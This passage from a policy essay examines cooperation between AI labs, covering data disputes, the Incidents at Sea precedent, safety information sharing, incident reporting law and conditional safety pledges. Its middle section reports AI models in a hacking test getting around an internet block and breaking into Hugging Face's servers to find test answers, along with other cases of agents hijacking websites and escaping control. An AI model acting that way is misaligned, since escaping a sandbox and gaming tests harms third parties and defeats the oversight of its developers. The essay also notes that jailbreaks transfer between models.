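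This can happen even when people are not selfish. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, surveyed people who had no stake in a game of this kind and found that they held clear but conflicting views about fair contributions. Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, built a model in which people with cooperative motives fail to reach a deal because they follow different norms. Talking may not be enough to resolve this. *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations* reports an experiment in which group members could communicate regularly and reward one another. Groups of similar members achieved the best possible total, but where efficiency conflicted with equality, members' concern for equality could keep a group from reaching it.

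Data use among AI labs fits this description well, since labs and their critics appeal to at least four different rules, each with a plausible justification. But in all these experiments, people quarrelled about the fund they were supposed to support. None tested whether a dispute over one rule spreads to a separate agreement that everyone understands in the same way. Two labs could disagree completely about distillation and still agree on what counts as a dangerous flaw and when to report it. They could further reduce the risk of the dispute spreading by stating in the safety agreement that a complaint about data does not justify withholding a warning.

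### Resentment of hypocrisy

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal. Someone who condemns a practice implies that they do not engage in it. In the first of four studies, condemning bad behaviour made a person seem more moral. In the second, condemnation was more convincing than a direct claim to behave well.

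In the third study, participants judged someone who illegally downloaded music. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, they thought worse of this character for condemning illegal downloads than for flatly denying having made any. Participants in the fourth study judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn a practice but admit that they sometimes engage in it, no more harshly than people who engaged in it and said nothing about it.

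If this explanation is right, a lab's openness matters more than its consistency. OpenAI argues in public that it may train on copyrighted material, so its complaints about distillation are unlikely to make anyone think it asks permission for everything it uses. The explanation would also mean that people would resent a lab much more if it condemned distillation while secretly distilling its rivals. Musk's admission about xAI falls in between, since he made it publicly but only under questioning.

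The studies measured what people thought of characters in short descriptions. Participants did not have to decide whether to work with a hypocrite or give up anything to punish one. They were also bystanders, while a lab that has lost training data or customers to a rival has reasons to be angry besides the hypocrisy.

Resentment over a data dispute could weaken or strengthen cooperation. If it makes mutual cooperation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma feel worth 2.5 instead of 3, the minimum discount factor needed for a grim trigger to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.625. But resentment can make threats more believable, because an angry lab may retaliate even when doing so harms itself.

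### From people to companies

Most of this evidence concerns individuals. The Lausanne students were anonymous to each other and earned about 31 Swiss francs each. They could not explain a suspicious move, write a contract or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Labs can do all three, which should make them better at stopping a dispute from spreading.

There is also evidence for linkage from real companies. Montez and colleagues list studies of airlines, hotels, cement makers, telephone companies, hospitals and banks, some of which found patterns consistent with weaker competition between companies that meet in many markets. It is hard to show that the contact caused this, because such companies may differ from others in other ways. The studies also concern competition for customers in similar markets, where a manager can easily answer a price cut in one city with a price cut in another.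 Withholding a safety warning in response to distillation is a less obvious way to retaliate, and may endanger the lab that does it.

The way a lab is organised probably helps keep disputes over data separate from cooperation on safety. Lawyers and security staff deal with distillation, while safety researchers deal with their counterparts at other labs, whom they may know and respect. Askell and colleagues point out that people in companies care about the effects of their products, which models of companies as purely profit-driven leave out. They add that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. A lab that assumes a rival's safety team will behave like the rival's sales team might therefore help bring that about.

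A chief executive with a personal grievance can override this separation by forbidding staff to talk to a competitor, whatever the safety team thinks. Findings about individual resentment therefore apply best to labs where one person has a lot of control.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

Rival governments have sometimes maintained safety agreements during much worse disputes than the one over distillation. In the 1960s, US and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some ships collided. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each side promised to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other's formations and keep its surveillance ships at a safe distance. The navies also agreed not to simulate attacks on each other and to meet every year to review complaints.

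Two years after the agreement came into force, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo (2012). Relations between the two countries were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not account for the whole decline. The period when relations got worse is more instructive.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the following April the US Navy complained of eight incidents in which Soviet forces had allegedly harassed the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review of the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans attended but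 declined the more extravagant entertainment, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet Navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships at the recovery site. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the United States protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped. At the next review, an American admiral found the Soviets eager to restore confidence.

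The reviews were not completely separate from other disputes. In 1985 the US defense secretary delayed the review by six months after the killing of a US Army major in East Germany. But the reviews continued in those years while all other contacts between the two militaries were suspended, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement was easier to protect than a safety agreement between labs might be. A collision endangers both crews immediately, so each captain has a reason to avoid one whatever the other side does. The navies could usually see who had broken the rules. They also left out issues they could not settle. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopaedia entry, records that the United States insisted on excluding encounters between submarines. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances and the Americans refused, and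 a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute reported that this was still unresolved after 45 years. The agreement limited a dangerous side effect of the rivalry, not the rivalry itself, and the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues that it did not even ease tension between the two countries.

Other rivals have cooperated on similarly narrow matters. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. In November 2024, the US and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. These are selected successes, so they show that rivals can keep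 safety cooperation separate from other disputes, but not how often they manage it.

Talks between the US and Chinese militaries about safety at sea show how cooperation on safety can fail. Beginning in 1998, the two countries adopted many of the same rules as the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. But over the next two decades, China's central government repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually because of US actions on Taiwan. The Naval Institute's article on the talks suggests that their lower political status made them easier to cut, since only the two defence ministries had signed, while the 1972 agreement bound the US and Soviet governments.

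The article also blames publicity. The US and Soviet navies documented and discussed incidents privately, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Today each side is more likely to learn of an alleged violation through social media, which makes such an admission unlikely. Anthropic and the White House have also made their distillation accusations publicly, and a Chinese lab that privately accepted one of them would find it very hard to admit it.

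## What does a lab risk when it shares safety information with a rival?

A lab that shares safety information with a rival exposes its weaknesses and plans, and the rival may use the information to build better products. A promise to use a rival's safety report only for safety is a promise about data use, and this is the most direct link between data-use norms and safety agreements. If a lab has broken other promises about data use, its rivals therefore have a direct reason to worry about sharing safety reports with it.

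### What each kind of information exposes

Jailbreak reports are valuable to other labs because a prompt that gets past one model's restrictions often works on others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that text designed to defeat small open models also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. A lab that sends a report also admits that its safeguards failed, and the rival's sales staff could tell customers. The rival could also use a large collection of jailbreaks as training data.

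Threat indicators are signs that someone is attacking or misusing a model, such as details of suspicious accounts and networks. Sharing them can reveal to a rival how the lab detects misuse, and may expose customer information the lab has promised to keep private.

Findings about an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help someone develop a biological weapon, can reveal to a rival how advanced the model is. If the lab also shares its test questions, the rival could train a model on them. That model would then score well without being any safer, and neither lab could learn much about it from the test.

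A lab exposes the most when it gives a rival access to an unreleased model. The rival's testers can ask the model about anything, and its answers can be used to distill it, which means training another model to imitate it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of this risk in 2025 by focusing their joint evaluation on released models.

### When sharing pays

Let V be the value of what a lab gets back for sharing, E the cost of exposing the information, q the chance that the rival misuses it, and M the loss if that happens. Sharing pays only if

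V > E + q × M,

so the highest chance of misuse a lab can accept is (V − E)/M. The table uses invented values.

| What the lab shares | V | E | M | Highest acceptable chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | 5 | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| A jailbreak report | 8 | 2 | 20 | 30% |
| A dangerous-capability finding | 10 | 4 | 40 | 15% |
| Access to an unreleased model | 20 | 10 | 200 | 5% |

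A lab that puts the chance of misuse by a rival at 10% would share everything except access to its unreleased model. Suppose it then learns that the rival has broken a third lab's terms by training on that lab's outputs, and it raises its estimate to 20%. It would stop sharing dangerous-capability findings but keep sharing jailbreak reports and threat indicators.

The dispute may also make the lab doubt that it will get anything back. If it expects a return only 70% of the time, sharing a jailbreak report gains it 5.6 on average instead of 8. That is less than the expected loss of 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6, so the lab would withhold its jailbreaks too, though threat indicators would still be worth sharing.

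Sharing some safety information can benefit a lab even if the rival sends nothing in return. A disaster at one lab could bring strict regulation on all of them, so each gains when a rival fixes a dangerous flaw. If that gain is worth 3 to the sender, sharing a jailbreak report is worthwhile as long as the chance of misuse is below 5%. A lab may therefore warn even a rival it has no agreement with, but only if it is fairly sure the rival will not misuse the warning.

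### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement for sharing between US labs is a voluntary agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sets out three categories of information:

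- Vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement also sets purpose limits, which restrict what a recipient may do with information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive in only nine ways, all related to safety or security. For example, they may use it to improve their threat detection or to check their own systems for a reported flaw.

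One of the nine allows members to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning a model, provided that this addresses known safety gaps. Labs that forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs have therefore agreed to let one another use their safety information in training for a limited purpose. The rule is also consistent, since all six companies accept the limits they impose on the others.

It is hard to tell whether a company has kept to limits on how it uses shared safety data, because outsiders cannot easily find out what data a model was trained on. A lab can use a collection of jailbreaks to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests, but the same data may help the model stop refusing harmless ones, which makes it a better product. Information about how a model finds security flaws could likewise help a rival improve its coding model.

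Penalties are less effective when misuse is hard to detect. Suppose a lab would gain 12 by misusing a rival's report and lose 30 if caught. The penalty deters it only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 120. When detection is that unlikely, members depend largely on one another's good faith, and they have reason to doubt the good faith of a lab that has ignored other people's terms in the past.

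The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says the agreement has worked. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the FMF had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have harmless or dangerous purposes. In May, the FMF added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

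Outsiders cannot check this because the FMF has not published the text of the agreement, the number of reports, each company's contribution or any penalty for misuse. The members could be sharing their most sensitive findings or only those they risk little by sharing. The worked example suggests that companies that don't fully trust each other would do the second.

The agreement also leaves out important companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the FMF. The FMF planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. Admitting SpaceXAI would be a good test of whether data disputes matter, because OpenAI would have to decide whether to give a list of its models' weaknesses to a lab that admits to having distilled them.

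### Duties to report incidents

In its May brief, the FMF distinguishes information sharing, in which participants both give and receive information, from incident reporting and incident response. It uses "incident reporting" only for formal notices to an authority, usually required by law, and "incident response" for the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

Reciprocity matters most when labs share information voluntarily. A lab with a legal duty to report an incident must do so whatever its rivals do, and it reports to a government office rather than a competitor. The FMF runs the voluntary exchange, and its slides for a May workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

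The main legal duties are as follows:

- California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a deadline of 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. The duty takes effect on 1 January 2027.
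- The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report that range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms.

Rivals do not normally see the incident reports that labs submit to California. The state's law, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention other labs. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary without company names. Leaving out the names may offer little anonymity, because so few companies build frontier models that a rival could often guess which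 one had the incident.

EU law also protects the confidentiality of what companies submit. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law allows European authorities to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so a report could reach the US government. They want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. Without that power, a lab could report a flaw promptly while its rivals' models remained open to the same attack.

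Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a lab, but it also stops competitors from learning from the report, so legally required reporting can't replace voluntary sharing. The FMF warns that the two can also interfere with each other. If telling other companies about a problem can trigger a duty to report it, a careful lawyer will advise the lab not to tell them.

The FMF and Arnold and Llerena disagree about how much companies should have to report. The FMF, which represents the companies that would have to write the reports, prefers narrow definitions, arguing that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena think the existing definitions are far too narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require that someone has already suffered harm, and by then the government would probably know anyway. Arnold and Llerena would keep the burden low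 by letting companies send a brief notice first and the details later.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to its disclosure

An incident in July 2026 showed how little the law then required. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off and internet access blocked. The models got around the block and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

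OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. It detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The company gives these dates in its OpenAI technical report:

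| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects this to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent was running on. For five days, other labs could not have known whether it was one of theirs.

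OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of detecting the activity and told the public a day later. It also warned the maker of the software the models had exploited to reach the internet. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was releasing preliminary findings to help defenders, but it did not mention a separate warning to rival labs. Unless those labs received one privately or through the FMF, they learned the details when everyone else did.

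The law probably did not require any of this. At a hearing in August, an official from California's emergency services office testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena explain why the case was doubtful. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. In that kind, a model deceives its developer in a way that the test was not designed to provoke and that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet.

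Rivals learned from OpenAI's disclosure that it had an unreleased research model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and something about how it tested such models. The legal and political consequences were probably worse for OpenAI. California's attorney general opened an investigation, members of Congress demanded records, and California sued in November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of every incident it knew about.

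This case is weak evidence that a lab should say as little as possible, though another lab might draw that conclusion. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it. The lawsuit also accuses the company of deception and of obstructing the investigation, not of disclosing too much.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They may have been reciprocating, since a lab loses less by admitting a fault after a rival has done so. They could equally have been responding to public pressure or trying to disclose the incidents before a journalist reported them. Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete, as Reuters in September linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

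OpenAI also controlled what outsiders could examine. It allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study the models' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Rivals could therefore learn a good deal about what the models did, but much less about which precautions had failed.

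California may soon expand incident reporting and require independent testing. The state published recommendations to do both on 18 November, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but they are not law. Other states could follow if California changes its rules, since its law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

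### How other industries share

Competitors in other industries have shared safety information for decades. Their arrangements differ mainly in who holds the information, how others may use it and what happens to a company that behaves badly.

| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Main limit on its use | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential aviation reports | NASA, which removes names | The aviation regulator cannot normally use reports to punish people | The regulator can act on evidence from elsewhere |
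| Cybersecurity sharing centres | A centre that serves its member companies | Labels show how far each item may travel | Loss of access |
| Nuclear peer review | An institute that the industry set up | Results stay largely within the industry | Pressure from other companies, higher insurance costs, action by the regulator |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | A chemical trade association | Not designed mainly for sharing | Almost none in practice |
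| FMF agreement | The FMF and its members | Nine safety and security uses | None made public |

The US aviation safety reporting system grew out of a failure to share information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

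The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust the system. It is harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons.

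Those reports come from individuals, who have no market share to lose. A closer parallel with AI labs is a programme that the FAA and the airlines began in 2007, in which competing airlines pool flight data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and looks for hazards that no airline could spot alone. Each airline can compare itself with the whole industry without seeing a competitor's records. A similar intermediary could tell AI labs that a jailbreak works on several models without revealing which lab found it. In the worked example, that would lower the losses from both exposure and misuse.

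Companies in banking, energy and other industries share warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres, which US firms began to set up in the late 1990s. Members often use colour labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. A red item is only for the people who receive it directly, while a green one may circulate within the wider community. The labels govern who may see a warning more than what recipients may do with it, so they would not stop a lab from training on a report it was allowed to read.

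Cybersecurity also shows that companies may share little even when sharing is legal and easy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchange threat information, and the government built an automated system for exchanging it. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. Its departure had a large effect because a few participants had supplied much of the information. An exchange between six AI companies could be at least as vulnerable to the loss of one participant.

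Nuclear operators went further and let competitors inspect them through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. As with the TWA crash, there had been a warning. A valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months before one did at Three Mile Island, but the lesson had not reached the operators there.

The institute sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how the institute responded to serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the regulator had found operators asleep on duty. The institute wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and senior managers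 soon left.

US nuclear reactors became much more reliable in the years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which power companies inspected one another's plants, was not solely responsible, because regulators also tightened their rules after the accident. Unlike AI labs, most of the institute's members in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a company could admit a weakness without losing customers to the one that inspected it.

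The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside checks or penalties. Chemical companies in the United States adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. The trade association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

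A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants. It found that participation raised toxic air pollution by about 16% on average. Companies could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work expected of them.

Responsible Care was mainly a promise to behave well, which is easier to fake than a useful jailbreak report. If a company sends the FMF nothing of value, the other five members can notice. They will find it much harder to notice a company that contributes generously but also uses their reports to improve its products. To detect that, the FMF or an independent auditor would need to inspect members' training records. Members would also need to agree in advance on a penalty, such as suspension from the exchange. The bipartisan antitrust bill endorsed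 in Just Security would go partway towards this by protecting only companies with reasonable internal controls on other uses of the information they receive.

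## What have the labs promised on safety, and on what conditions?

Labs have made three kinds of safety pledge, which differ in whether and how they depend on other labs' conduct. An unconditional pledge binds a lab whatever its rivals do. A matching pledge binds it only if its rivals do the same. A pledge with an escape clause binds it from the start but lets it do less if its rivals are less careful or are catching up.

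Under either a matching pledge or an escape clause, a lab may stop being careful when its rivals are not. Two labs with escape clauses start out careful and stay that way until the condition in one of the clauses is met, but two labs with matching pledges can each wait indefinitely for the other to go first without breaking their word.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The early pledges were unconditional. In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, for example, to have independent experts help test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

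At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that would define intolerable risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. One of the 16 was the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, which US security agencies later accused of distilling US models.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made those commitments. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven companies got no points for protecting their model weights. The scores reflect only public information, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have got no points for it. Even so, OpenAI's high score is weak evidence against judging a lab's safety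 promises by its data use, since few labs have attracted more complaints about scraping.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against risk management standards from other industries. None scored above 35%. The scores measure how good the promises were, not whether the companies kept them, and a vague promise is easy to keep.

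### Escape clauses in the safety frameworks

The companies' own frameworks are less absolute than the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

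In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised almost unconditionally to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It went further in 2026, when it revised the policy to say it would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

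| Framework | When the company may do less | What the clause still requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | No stated minimum |
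| Anthropic, 2026 | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | No stated minimum |

OpenAI's clause is the closest to reciprocity in the game-theory sense, because a rival's bad conduct triggers it and the response is limited. Anthropic's clause depends instead on a rival's competitive position. A competitor with perfect safeguards could release Anthropic from its promise just by catching up, which it could do by distilling Claude.

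The clause would also do little if every lab adopted it. Only one lab at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to delay, and not for long. Suppose a lab is five months ahead and regards a two-month lead as significant. If its rivals keep moving at the same speed while it waits, it can resume after three months.

The case for such clauses is reasonable, since the world may be no safer if a careful lab stops and a careless one takes the lead. But rivals cannot easily check whether Anthropic still believes it has a significant lead, so they cannot tell when the promise applies. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

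Even a promise that does not mention rivals can be hard to enforce when its trigger is vague. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, it will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company said it had deactivated the research model involved. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the incident had also led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. Rivals could see that OpenAI had acted, but not whether it was keeping its pledge.

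### Promises to match

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would decide whether a project met these conditions, which gave it a lot of discretion.

The clearest matching pledge came in June 2026, when the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

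Anthropic's promise to pause applies only if several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would stop under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Nobody has built such a system, so Anthropic can keep this promise today without doing anything. Anthropic also used the word "expect", which is a weaker commitment than "will".

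Together, the essay and the revised safety policy describe when Anthropic would slow down. It would delay alone while it is well ahead, and would slow down with others if they could prove they were doing the same. In a close race, where it is neither well ahead nor able to verify a joint pause, neither text obliges it to slow down.

In July, employees of several labs asked the US government, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with a count of signatures by company.

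| Company | Signatures counted | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because they are based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Staff at Meta also signed, but Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But supporting a request to the government is much easier than accepting a limit, and neither company committed to slowing down by any particular amount.

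Some legislators thought the labs should not wait for Washington. In a 4 September statement posted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Eight days later, one lab took a smaller step on its own.

### The exchange of 12 September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

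Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other labs. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise about pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators for much the same purpose.

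The other pledges in the essay were conditional. Amodei wrote that democratic countries could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. This condition applies the logic of Anthropic's escape clause to countries.

Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) set out the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*:

- At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published the essay.
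- At 11 a.m., Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right".
- At 12.30 p.m., Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier.
- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Only Altman promised to do what Anthropic was doing. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. (A group of chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies six days after the essay appeared, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement.)

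This looks like reciprocity, but both companies were also under heavy political pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the danger of AI, members of Congress were demanding action, and midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. In July, Altman had talked about the need to slow down, and the day before the essay appeared he told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year.

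Amodei's influence is therefore clearer in Altman's choice of measure than in his general support for slowing down. Altman adopted a particular proposal within three hours of its publication and used Anthropic's standard of "employee-like access". Without the essay, OpenAI might well have done something about safety, but it probably would not have chosen this measure.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their own pace without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the campaign was an attempt to capture regulators or an election-season stunt. Letting in outside evaluators did not meet this challenge, because a lab can do that and still go as fast as it likes.

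### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed a theory of such unilateral moves during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT, as a way for two hostile powers to reduce tension when neither trusted the other enough to sign a treaty.

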